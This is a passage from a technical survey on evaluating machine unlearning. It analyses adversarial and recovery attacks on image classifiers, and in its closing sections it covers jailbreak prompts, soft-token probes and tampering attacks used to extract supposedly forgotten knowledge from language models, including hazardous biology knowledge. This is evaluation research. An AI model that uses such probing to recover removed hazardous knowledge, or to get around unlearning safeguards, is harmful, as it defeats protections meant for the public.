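| CIFAR-10, RURK | 88.9% | 76.7% | 38.1% | 0.52 |

The size of the noise alone can change the verdict. Without noise, Fisher recognised more forget images than both the retrained model and RURK, but at τ = 0.0314 it recognised fewer than either. NTK is the only unlearning method in the table that recognised more than the retrained model at every noise level.

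One of the paper's main findings, that about 7 percent of CIFAR-10 forget images have leftover knowledge, comes from NGD at τ = 0.031. At almost the same noise level, the NGD model recognised only 9 percent of noisy copies, while the retrained model recognised 73 percent. For most images, then, unlearning removed far more than retraining would have. Both findings can be true, but the share of images with a ratio above 1 does not describe the model's general behaviour near the forget set. That share also depends on τ. For NTK on small CIFAR-5, it rises from 3 percent at τ = 0.003 to 48 percent at τ = 0.031, whereas for NGD it peaks at 9.3 percent and then falls.

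The ratio also depends on which retrained model is used. The rates in the table seem to come from a single set of models, and the retrained model in that set misclassified 13 percent of the unperturbed forget images on small CIFAR-5. Retrained models averaged 8.3 percent over the three runs of the main experiment, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. NTK's recognition rate of 93 percent is 1.07 times that of the retrained model in the table, 1.01 times the average, and 0.98 times that of a retrained model one standard deviation better than average. With 100 forget images, repeating the retraining could move NTK across the threshold.

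### Why PGD may give a different verdict

Hsu and colleagues do not test why the verdicts differ between perturbations. Their set-up suggests several explanations, all of which are inferences.

A strong attack may reduce both models to the same very low success rate. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a colour value across the whole allowed range at τ = 0.03, and attacks of this strength usually leave an undefended network with almost no correct answers. On small CIFAR-5, the original and retrained models share a pre-training procedure, so an attack on one probably works on the other. If the unlearned model recognised 90 copies under noise and the retrained model 60, each could recognise only 2 under PGD. The ratio would then fall from 1.5 to 1 even though the unlearned model had kept its extra knowledge. If neither model recognises any copy, the ratio is undefined. SSD's constant value of exactly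 1 looks more like a default for such cases than a measurement.

Computing the attack only on the unlearned model also biases the ratio downwards. Suppose two models are equally robust, and an attack computed on one leaves that model with 10 correct answers and the other with 40. The ratio is 0.25 if the evaluator computes the attack on the unlearned model and 4 if the evaluator computes it on the retrained one. Reporting both ratios would show how much the score depends on this choice. The bias makes the results for NTK, NGD and SCRUB more surprising, because these unlearned models did better than the retrained model even though the images were designed to fool the unlearned ones. Their gradients may have been less useful for computing the attack, as can happen when a model is almost certain of its answer.

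The attack also pushes each copy towards a random wrong label, so the more successful it is, the fewer copies the unlearned model labels correctly. An evaluator could instead search towards the true label and count how often the retrained model mislabels the resulting images.

These explanations mostly imply that PGD will hide leftover knowledge, but the researchers also report the opposite case. When they trained RURK with different perturbation sizes, its ratios under noise and FGSM stayed near 1 at small τ, while PGD still revealed residual knowledge. The effect was much weaker for the version trained at τ = 0.1. PGD is therefore not always the more lenient test, so a fixed allowance cannot correct for the choice of perturbation.

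Publishing the two recognition rates under PGD would resolve much of this. If both rates were 2 percent, that would support the first explanation, whereas if both were 70 percent, that would mean the methods match retraining under attack. The score Ha and colleagues use avoids some of these difficulties because it has no denominator that can fall to zero and tests every method on the same attacked images, which may be why it was more consistent.

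### RURK, a method that trains on perturbed forget images

Hsu and colleagues designed RURK to keep residual knowledge from rising above 1. Without a retrained model to compare with, they lower only the numerator, by fine-tuning the original model with the loss

L = L(retain) − λ₁ L(forget) − λ₂ L(perturbed forget)

Lowering L reduces the error on the retain set and raises it on the forget images and their perturbed copies. In theory, the copies should be ones the model still recognises. To save time, the researchers use one copy with Gaussian noise at τ = 0.03 for each forget image, whether or not the model recognises it. They fine-tune for two epochs.

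The main measure of the result is the average gap, which is the mean absolute difference from the retrained model in retain accuracy, forget error, test accuracy and the failure rate of a membership attack. RURK has the smallest average gap on all three data sets. Its gap is 2.60 points on small CIFAR-5, against 3.23 for NTK, and 5.26 on ImageNet-100, against 6.79 for GD. On CIFAR-10, RURK and NegGrad+ are practically tied at 2.65 and 2.71.

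The perturbed copies clearly matter on small CIFAR-5, where both forget terms have a weight of 0.03. With τ = 0, which makes the copies identical to the originals, RURK still recognised every forget image. It misclassified 5.7 percent of them with τ = 0.03 and 29.7 percent with τ = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, however, the perturbed term has a weight of only 0.00045, about 1/67 that of the ordinary forget term. Hsu and colleagues attribute RURK's lower residual knowledge compared with NegGrad+ to the perturbed images. An equally plausible reason is that NegGrad+ gives the ordinary forget images a weight of only 0.001, a thirtieth of RURK's.

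RURK can also push the model too far from the retrained model. At τ = 0.0314 on CIFAR-10, it disagreed with the retrained model on 53 percent of noisy copies, while the original model, which had forgotten nothing, disagreed on 26 percent. RURK's disagreement on this data set was higher at every noise level, including zero. On small CIFAR-5, its disagreement was lower than the original model's (5 versus 14.5 percent at τ = 0.0125). Such damage is hard to detect with a score whose values below 1 are considered tolerable, and an attacker might identify forgotten images because the model fails unusually often on their noisy copies.

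#### Training with other perturbations

The researchers also trained RURK on small CIFAR-5 with images perturbed by FGSM and PGD. For comparison, the retrained model's forget error is 8.3 percent and its membership figure is 27.0 percent.

| Training perturbation | Forget error | Membership attack fails | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.7% | 33.3% | 2.60 |
| FGSM | 4.3% | 28.7% | 1.64 |
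| PGD, 1 step | 12.3% | 46.7% | 6.77 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 2.0% | 27.3% | 1.88 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.7% | 20.0% | 3.73 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks remove residual knowledge more effectively than noise, but their results support this only weakly. The advantage of FGSM and five-step PGD over noise comes almost entirely from the membership attack, whose failure rate has a standard deviation of about 12 to 14 points over three runs. The version trained with noise is closer to retraining on forget error than the FGSM or PGD version. The average gap also includes no measurement on perturbed images, so it cannot show directly which version has less residual knowledge.

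More PGD steps led to less forgetting, possibly because of how the researchers use the attacks. For FGSM and PGD, they choose a random wrong label, perturb the image towards it with the library's targeted attack and train the model to give that label. After ten steps, the model probably gives that label already, so training on the image changes little. After one short step, the model still gives the true label, so training has a much stronger effect. FGSM takes a single full-size step, and its forget error falls between those of one-step and five-step PGD, as this explanation predicts.

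*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* also describes an unlearning method that trains on adversarial versions of the forget images, and its method worked better with a stronger attack. Replacing ten-step PGD with a variant of FGSM made the method worse at removing 10 or 50 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, although it still outperformed earlier methods. The FGSM variant found adversarial images much further from the originals than PGD did. The best perturbation for training thus depends on how the method uses it, and a method's success with one perturbation is little evidence of which perturbation an evaluator should use.

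### How much the inevitability theorem guarantees

Hsu and colleagues' theorem that disagreement near forget samples is "inevitable" applies to methods that satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning, a formal guarantee borrowed from privacy research. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. Smaller ε and δ make the guarantee stricter. This ε is unrelated to perturbation size.

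If all images lie on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and the two models agree on at most half of it, they disagree on an image, or on some point within distance τ of it, with probability at least

2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)) · {1 − O[√(π/8) · exp(−2ε − (d − 1)τ²/2)]}

The expression in curly brackets is at most 1, so the guaranteed probability cannot exceed the factor in front. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that factor is 0.00002/0.632, or about 0.00003. So the theorem guarantees disagreement near an image in only roughly one case in 32,000, however large d and τ are.

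For a fixed δ, the factor grows as ε shrinks, so a stricter guarantee appears to make disagreement more likely. With δ = 0.00001, the factor is 0.02 at ε = 0.001 and 2 at ε = 0.00001, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The cause seems to be a step in the proof that uses an upper bound as if it were a lower bound. The bound comes from a lemma, which shows that the two models' probabilities differ by more than a factor of e^(2ε) with probability at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)).

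The assumption about agreement is much stronger than the conclusion. If the models disagree on at least half of the sphere, a random point already has at least a 50 percent chance of disagreement. In 3,072 dimensions, at least 84 percent of the sphere lies within 0.03 of such a region, whatever the values of ε and δ. But forget images are not random points on a sphere, and Hsu and colleagues do not measure how much of the sphere their models agree on. They say only that the assumption is easy to satisfy with more than two classes. In their experiments, the models disagreed with the retrained model on 6 to 18 percent of unperturbed forget images.

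Real images have colour values between 0 and 1, so they lie in a cube instead of on a sphere. Hsu and colleagues regard the sphere as the stricter setting and expect their result to carry over to the cube, but an earlier theorem about ordinary adversarial examples gives reason for caution. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that most images in a cube have an adversarial example nearby, provided the data are not too concentrated. For l∞ perturbations, the kind that FGSM and PGD use, its guarantees are much weaker on the cube than on the sphere. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) states the condition more exactly. The probability that an image has an adversarial example nearby approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows if the density of each class stays bounded. Photographs occupy a very small part of the cube, so their density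 there may be too high for the theorem to guarantee much.

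## Attacks that try to bring the forgotten label back

The PGD attacks used for OU@ε and residual knowledge push an image away from its true label or towards a wrong one. An evaluator can also do the opposite and search for a small change to a forget image that makes the unlearned model give the forgotten label again. *Verifying Robust Unlearning* (Xuan and Li, 2025) describes such an attack, the Unlearning Mapping Attack, and uses it to test existing unlearning methods.

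### What the attack measures

The evaluator needs the original model, the unlearned model and the forget images. For each forget image x, PGD searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

D( p(x + δ; θᵤ), p(x; θ) )

while changing no colour value by more than ε. D is again a measure of the difference between two outputs. The original model's output on the unperturbed image is the target, and the gradient comes from the unlearned model. The evaluator then counts how many perturbed images receive the forgotten label. The share that do is the recovery rate.

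An attack's recovery rate is a lower bound, because the attack can miss a perturbation that would bring the forgotten label back. When Xuan and Li varied the number of steps in an attack on SalUn, more steps generally recovered more images.

### One class removed from CIFAR-10

Xuan and Li removed the airplane class from a ResNet-50 classifier and ran each unlearning method with ten random seeds. Besides Random Label and SalUn, they tested fine-tuning on the retain set, influence unlearning (which estimates the forget images' effect on the parameters and subtracts it) and l1-sparse (which fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty that shrinks many weights towards zero). The table gives the percentage of forget images each model recognised, with standard deviations.

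| Method | No attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random Label | 0 | 5.82 ± 5.23 | 26.64 ± 18.28 |
| SalUn | 0 | 7.13 ± 9.59 | 26.87 ± 16.39 |
| l1-sparse | 0 | 98.30 ± 0.41 | 99.90 ± 0.04 |
| Influence unlearning | 8.76 ± 5.70 | 99.12 ± 0.38 | 99.87 ± 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 20.55 ± 4.18 | 99.96 ± 0.03 | 99.98 ± 0.02 |

Without an attack, Random Label, SalUn and l1-sparse all match the retrained model exactly. Under an attack of size 8/255, l1-sparse differs from the other two by more than 90 points. Random Label and SalUn remain tied, since they differ by only 1.3 points, or about 0.4 standard errors. SalUn's recovery rate has a standard deviation larger than its average, and because the rate cannot be negative, at least one of its ten runs must have reached about 19 percent. A single run of each method could easily have made either Random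 Label or SalUn look clearly better than the other.

Random Label and SalUn train the model to give the forget images a different label, which the methods with high recovery rates never do. The attack starts from these same images. The relabeling probably moves the decision boundary away from them in particular, which would explain the ranking even if the two methods removed no more information than the others.

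Another version of the results, published without spreads, gives recovery rates at 8/255 of 73.0 percent for l1-sparse, 18.6 percent for Random Label and 6.0 percent for SalUn. The broad order is the same, but the l1-sparse rate differs by 25 points between the versions, far more than its spread over ten seeds. The training settings probably changed.

Xuan and Li report no random-noise baseline, so a rank correlation like the one for OU@ε cannot be computed from their results. They could have added a baseline with little extra work by recording the model's label before the attack's first step, since the attack starts from a random perturbation.

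Noise would probably have recovered almost nothing from the three tied methods, since a random direction rarely leads to one particular label. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) compared random and targeted perturbations of equal length on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The random ones sent fewer than 1 percent of images to the chosen class, and the targeted ones sent between 29 and 92 percent. If unlearned models behave similarly, noise would leave l1-sparse, Random Label and SalUn tied near zero, which would not contradict the ranking from the gradient search.

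### When every method reaches the ceiling

The same attack is less useful on the larger data sets. Xuan and Li removed five classes from CIFAR-100 and ten from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The table shows the percentage of forget images recognised before and after an attack of size 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after | Tiny-ImageNet, before | Tiny-ImageNet, after |
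|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random Label | 3.20 | 51.53 | 2.09 | 99.78 |
| SalUn | 4.13 | 61.57 | 5.95 | 99.98 |
| l1-sparse | 1.30 | 99.77 | 45.99 | 99.99 |
| Influence unlearning | 53.37 | 99.93 | 94.44 | 99.99 |

On CIFAR-100, the attack reveals differences that forget accuracy doesn't show. Random Label and SalUn are about five standard errors apart, and l1-sparse goes from the lowest rate of the four methods to almost 100 percent. On Tiny-ImageNet, every unlearned model reaches about 99.8 percent or more. The attack narrows the range across the four methods in the table from 92 points to 0.2. Random Label's lead would still count as a full place in a rank correlation, although it amounts to about ten images in 5,000.

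A smaller ε would probably reveal differences between the methods again. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial attacks, recommends plotting the attack's success rate against the size of the perturbation. For unlearning, this curve would show the size at which the forgotten label starts to return under each method, and an evaluator could compare the methods at sizes too small for the success rate to reach its maximum on any of them.

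### Whether recovery shows memory

Xuan and Li interpret recovery of the forgotten label as evidence that traces of the forgotten data remain in the model. Recovery could instead show only that the model is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, since a gradient attack can make an ordinary classifier predict almost any label.

On CIFAR-10, Hirano and Takemoto computed a single perturbation for each class and added it to every image. At 5 percent of the length of an average image, each perturbation made the model assign more than 80 percent of images to the chosen class, though about a tenth belonged to that class already. This length corresponds to a typical change of 6.7/255 per colour value, which is less than the recovery attack allows. The recovery attack also fits a separate perturbation to each image, so it should succeed more often.

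Xuan and Li respond to this objection by attacking the retrained model as well. Its recovery rate is zero on all three data sets, even at 16/255, which they take to suggest that the vulnerability comes from the unlearning methods. This result rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any classifier of this kind would give any label under attack. But the retrained model never learned to output the forgotten class. If it kept an output for that class, it was trained to lower that output's score on every image, so the attack may fail to produce the label for reasons unrelated to memory.

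Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove a related point in *Forgetting by Rewriting*. For any model, they construct another that gives identical outputs on every input but also carries all the original model's features in a hidden layer, connected to the output by zero weights. A recovery attack would give both models the same score. This construction is artificial, but they also give a simpler, realistic example. If an operator deletes the output unit for the forgotten class, no perturbation can bring the label back, even though every hidden layer is unchanged.

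Like Gao and colleagues' experiment, *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) found that probes, new classifiers trained on a model's features, could still recognise forgotten classes in a retrained model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an unlearned model's probe score with the range of scores from several models retrained with different seeds, rather than with zero. A score far above this range means that unlearning only hid the data, and a score far below it means that unlearning removed more than retraining would.

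#### What sample unlearning adds

In sample unlearning, the retrained model can give the right label because it learned the class from other images. This makes it a better control, and the results weaken the case for treating a recovered label as evidence of memory. Xuan and Li removed 5,000 random images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 10,000 from Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of these images that the retrained model recognised.

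| Data set | No attack | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.72 | 99.92 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 60.17 | 99.97 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the retrained model misclassified about 3,980 of the removed images before the attack and three after it. The model was never trained on these images, so the attack cannot have recovered anything learned from them. The unlearned models reached practically the same accuracy, between 99.94 and 100 percent on the three data sets.

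Xuan and Li conclude that all methods, including retraining, lack robustness in this case, and they acknowledge that a model can produce the right answer for removed data through generalisation. Retraining does fail if the goal is to stop anyone getting the label from the model, but the high rate is not evidence either way about whether a method has met the different goal of removing the influence of particular images.

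The attack even increased the errors of a membership test. The test wrongly flagged 63.9 percent of the removed Tiny-ImageNet images as training data of the retrained model before the attack, and 97.4 percent after it.

Hsu and colleagues say that Xuan and Li study how perturbations affect the unlearned model itself, while their own goal is to distinguish it from the retrained model. The recovery attack's success rate can't do this at a perturbation size of 8/255, where it is already at its maximum for both kinds of model. The attack could still help if the evaluator recorded the smallest perturbation that restores each image's label on each model. If the unlearned model consistently needed smaller perturbations than several retrained models, remaining memory of the forgotten data would be a reasonable explanation.

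#### Controls for class unlearning

In class unlearning, an evaluator could also attack images of retained classes. If an attack can make the unlearned model label trucks "airplane" as easily as it can airplanes, recovery shows only that the attack can produce the label, not that the model still recognises airplanes. Xuan and Li do not report this comparison for their classifiers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a suitable control in a study of backdoors, in which a hidden pattern, the trigger, makes a model give an attacker's chosen label. They edited the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network so that the trigger rarely worked. One training step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images then restored the backdoor, but the same step on a clean model left the attack's success near zero. The clean model had the same labels and lacked only the earlier training on the trigger, so fragility alone does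 not explain the difference.

Failed recovery is also weak evidence of forgetting. Random Label has a recovery rate of only 5.82 percent on CIFAR-10, yet Gao and colleagues' new classifier recognised most of the forgotten class from a Random Label model's features. The two experiments used different models, but together they suggest that a method can resist the attack while leaving most of the class information in the model.

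### Attacks that only lower accuracy

Running FGSM or PGD in the usual direction gives very different results. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* reports the percentage of test images recognised under both attacks. Besides the methods described above, it covers GAU (gradient ascent with a term that protects the retain set), KDU (which trains the model towards even probabilities on the forget images), DD-FT (which resets the last layer and fine-tunes on the retain set) and logit masking (which sets the forgotten class's score to minus infinity when the model is used).

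| Model | Forget, FGSM | Forget, PGD | Retain, FGSM | Retain, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 64.0 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0 | 80.2 | 66.2 |
| KDU | 32.4 | 14.6 | 80.3 | 63.9 |
| GAU | 0 | 0 | 25.1 | 20.0 |
| DD-FT | 0 | 0 | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| Logit masking | 0 | 0 | 82.0 | 65.2 |
| Random Label | 0 | 0 | 80.1 | 61.9 |
| SSD | 0.1 | 0 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| SalUn | 0 | 0 | 80.2 | 63.5 |
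| DAMP | 0 | 0 | 81.9 | 65.1 |

The zeros in the forget columns contain almost no information about hidden knowledge. The usual attack lowers the score of the true label, so it can't cause any more errors in a model that already misclassifies every forget image. Random Label and SalUn score zero here, but the recovery attack in Xuan and Li's experiments gets the forgotten label from both. Logit masking also scores zero, although it changes no weights, as the paper points out.

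The retain columns are more useful because they show that GAU badly damaged the other classes. Most other methods differ little from one another, and the percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 9,000, which suggests a single run. The paper does not state the size of the attack, but it was probably small, because the original model still recognised 64 percent of the retained images under PGD without any special protection.

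### When the gradient search fails

A low recovery rate can also mean that the search went wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences against adversarial attacks and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Some defences used operations without a proper derivative, some added randomness that changed the gradient at every evaluation, and others used a very long computation that made the gradient vanish or explode. Attacks adapted to these problems defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

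Useless gradients, a problem known as gradient masking, can also arise unintentionally. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), for example, studies this in networks trained to protect the privacy of their data.

The result of a recovery attack depends heavily on the loss that the search minimises. Suppose an unlearned model gives an image a probability of 0.99 for cat, 0.01 for dog and 10⁻⁸ for the forgotten class, deer. With cross-entropy towards deer, the gradient with respect to the deer score is almost −1, which gives the search a strong signal to raise that score. With the squared difference between the probabilities and the target (1 for deer, 0 for the rest), the gradient is about −4 × 10⁻⁸ for the deer score and −0.019 for the dog score, which is about 500,000 times as large. The search therefore starts by pushing the image towards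 dog, and it may never find deer even if a suitable perturbation exists. Xuan and Li list mean squared error, binary cross-entropy and KL divergence as possible losses, so an evaluator who reports a low recovery rate should state which one was used.

Several ways of unlearning could plausibly cause such failures:

- Gradient ascent raises the error on the forget images without an upper limit, so it can make the forgotten class's probability so small that the computer rounds it to zero.
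- Random Label and SalUn train similar images towards unrelated labels. This may make the output change abruptly around the forget images, so that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the next.
- Logit masking removes the gradient for the forgotten label altogether.
- Training on attacked images can teach a model to disrupt the attack instead of removing what the attack finds.

Lowering only the bias of the forgotten class does not belong on this list. It subtracts a constant from the class's score, so the score's gradient with respect to the image stays the same and the search just has to raise the score by a larger amount.

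When Xuan and Li trained Random Label on images altered by their own attack, the recovery rate at 8/255 fell from 18.6 to 1.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 84.8 to 20.3 percent on CIFAR-100. Random Label varies so much between runs that the CIFAR-10 drop is hard to interpret, but the CIFAR-100 drop is too large for that variation to explain. However, they used the same attack for training and testing, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against because it tends to overestimate robustness. Testing with a different attack would show how much of the improvement is real.

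#### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a failed search:

- A one-step attack beats one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient beats one that uses it.
- An attack with no size limit does not always succeed.
- A larger perturbation limit does not increase success.
- Random sampling finds examples that the gradient attack missed.

The last sign means that random noise can also be used to check PGD in unlearning evaluations. If noisy copies of a forget image receive the forgotten label where PGD found nothing within the same limit, the PGD result is wrong. In the residual-knowledge results, some methods failed under noise but passed under PGD, but this is not an example of the sign because that PGD attack was searching for wrong labels rather than the forgotten one.

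The check needs many samples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends at least 10,000 noise samples per image, and Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes such a check on an ordinary classifier, which found no adversarial example among 100,000 random points around each image on which PGD had failed. At 95 percent confidence, finding none in 100,000 means that adversarial examples make up less than about 0.003 percent of the region sampled. A careful gradient search could still find one, so although noise can show that a search missed an adversarial example, finding none doesn't confirm that the search worked.

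*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows with a counterexample that a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on useless gradients. The 2019 guide suggests further tests, such as doubling the number of steps and transferring attacks from a similar model.

No published study appears to have applied the full set of checks to unlearned classifiers. Xuan and Li's results cover a small part of the set. Recovery rates rose with the perturbation limit, as they should if the search works, but for Random Label and SalUn on CIFAR-10 they reached only about 27 percent at 16/255. Xuan and Li do not report whether an attack with no perturbation limit would reach 100 percent on these classifiers.

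## The same question for language models and image generators

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. A pixel value can change by 0.01, but a token can only be replaced by a different token. An evaluator who wants to make a small random change to a text must therefore choose what kind of change to make, such as replacing a few tokens at random, rewording the text, or adding noise to the embeddings.

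The gradient-based counterpart also comes in two forms. An evaluator can optimise a prompt made of real tokens, but the gradient is then only a rough guide, because it describes the effect of tiny changes and swapping one token for another is a larger change. The evaluator can instead optimise embeddings directly. The resulting vectors, called soft tokens, need not match any word, so a user may be unable to type them.

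These changes to text have no common measure of size. A count of replaced tokens gives the same weight to replacing "the" as to replacing a surname, and a paraphrase can replace nearly every token while keeping the meaning. Embedding distance works for noise added to existing tokens but not for a probe that appends new ones. For images, an evaluator can at least match the size of noise and an attack under one norm at a time, but text changes often have no shared norm. Random search is also weak for text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

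### Whether scores keep their order when the text changes

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tested the metrics themselves. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and compared five metrics:

- Perplexity is high when the model finds the correct answer improbable.
- ROUGE-L measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.
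- Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly.
- KL divergence compares the model's predictions with the original model's.
- Extraction strength is the share of the answer that the model can complete word for word after seeing the rest. If it needs the first 5 of 20 tokens, the score is 0.75.

The researchers computed each metric before and after each of four changes: putting the questions into two jailbreak prompts, which press the model to answer; decoding the model's intermediate layers; briefly retraining the model on the forget set; and replacing 5 percent of the tokens in each text at random. They judged each metric by the Pearson correlation between its scores before and after the change, over 24 settings (two language models, three forget-set sizes and four unlearning methods).

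Extraction strength was the most stable metric, and was clearly more stable than perplexity and exact memorisation under retraining and decoding. ROUGE-L was the least stable under retraining, jailbreak prompts and token noise. Perplexity on the retained data had a negative correlation under decoding. Jailbreak prompts and token noise generally changed the scores less than retraining and decoding did.

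The token noise differs from noise on an image because the altered text also serves as the correct answer. Suppose a model has memorised a 20-token answer perfectly and the evaluator replaces one token in it. The model can then match the altered answer only beyond the replaced token, so its extraction strength falls from about 1 to about one half, averaged over the token's possible positions, even though the model has forgotten nothing.

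Wang and colleagues reason that a linear relationship preserves the ranking of the models. This is guaranteed only if the correlation is exactly 1. A high correlation over 24 mixed settings can come mostly from differences between the two language models or the forget sets, even if the ranking of methods changes within a setting.

Their main results include extraction strength for both the original and the paraphrased texts, so the two rankings of methods can be compared within each setting. The scores cover six methods. GA raises the error on the forget set. GD does this while also training on retained data, and KL does it while keeping the outputs on retained data close to the original model's. NPO is a gentler variant of GA, PO trains the model to answer "I don't know", and RMU disrupts the model's internal features. To compare the methods at a similar level of damage, the researchers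 mixed each unlearned model's parameters with the original's until the mixed model kept about 90 or 95 percent of the original's score on retained data. The table shows Spearman's rho between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores.

| Share of the data removed | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 5% | −0.09 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.94 |

Even the metric that did best in the robustness tests can rank methods quite differently when the wording changes. With 5 percent of the data removed from Phi-1.5, GA has the best score of the six methods on the original texts (0.296) and the worst on the paraphrases (0.235). The model scored 0.237 on the paraphrases before unlearning. Wang and colleagues suggest that GA sometimes overfits to the exact wording.

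The low values for Phi-1.5 call for some caution because the model scored only 0.16 to 0.24 on the paraphrased forget texts before unlearning, which left little room for methods to differ. The researchers may also have mixed the parameters separately for the two versions of the text, in which case more than the wording changed. With six methods, a rho below about 0.89 could also be due to chance.

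### Testing metrics on models with a known history

A preserved ranking does not show that a metric measures knowledge. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether metrics measure knowledge by training 60 versions of a small Llama model, 30 with the forget set's facts in the training data and 30 without. They call a metric faithful if it gives higher scores to the models that learned the facts. They measure faithfulness by forming all 900 pairs with one model from each group and calculating the share that the metric puts in the right order. Guessing would be expected to give 0.5.

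Their second test, robustness, starts from roughly 400 unlearned models and keeps those that are still useful and that the metric classifies as unlearned. The researchers then change the weights in two ways. They compress them to four bits, which adds no knowledge, so a metric loses points if its scores rise. They also retrain the models on the forget set for one epoch and compare the rise in score with the rise for a model that had never seen the data. If the unlearned model's score rises twice as much, the metric gets 0.5.

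Dorna and colleagues treat changes to the text as separate metrics rather than as stress tests. They argue that prompts take little compute and need no access to the weights, and they cite Wang and colleagues' finding that jailbreak prompts and token noise are weak tests. The table shows nine of their 12 metrics. Truth ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar wrong one, and the overall score combines all three columns.

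| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
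| ROUGE, jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership attack (MinK) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Paraphrasing raises ROUGE's faithfulness by 0.10 and lowers the probability score's by 0.11, so an evaluator cannot assume that a reworded test is better. The jailbreak prompt raises ROUGE's faithfulness by 0.04. With 30 models in each group, the standard error of a value near 0.8 is about 0.06 if the models are independent, so the 0.04 gain may be due to chance.

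None of the 12 metrics uses an optimised prompt, and the benchmark does not report whether unlearning methods rank the same across prompts. It does show that the ranking depends heavily on which scores the evaluator combines. GradDiff (the same method as GD) ranked last of eight, at 0.009, when the combined score included privacy, and first, at 0.87, when it covered only memorisation and general usefulness.

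Later work still focuses on changes to the weights. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) repeated the test with 20 metrics, and its own metric, based on the model's internal activations, ranked first with an overall score of 0.951. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same two tests, again with compression and relearning, to models that handle both images and text. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) instead replaced the model that grades the answers and found a stable pattern across 12 unlearning methods.

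### Optimised prompts and soft tokens

Soft tokens give an evaluator so much freedom that the result may reveal nothing about unlearning. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, counted how many soft tokens they had to add to a TOFU question before the model gave the correct answer. A model that has forgotten the answer should need more of them.

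For Llama-2, the average was 2.95 for the model trained on TOFU and between 3.06 and 3.40 for seven unlearned versions. The unmodified model, which was never trained on TOFU's invented authors, averaged 3.07. The standard deviations were all above 3 and no pair of models differed significantly, so a ranking of the seven methods by these averages would mostly reflect noise.

A second experiment explains why the models look alike, although the absence of a significant difference does not prove that they are equally hard to probe. Chen and colleagues optimised soft tokens to produce random character strings, which no training set would contain. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, more than any text in TOFU, and ten were enough for over 400. The information can therefore come from the optimised input instead of the model. Recovery attacks on classifiers have the same problem, because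 a strong enough search reaches the label whether or not the model has learned from the image.

An evaluator can limit this effect by requiring a single prompt to work for every question, since one prompt cannot easily contain all the answers. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, did this with 65 models produced by eight unlearning methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions under five kinds of prompt: two found by following the gradient, one found by searching for text to which the model assigns high probability, and two in ordinary prose.

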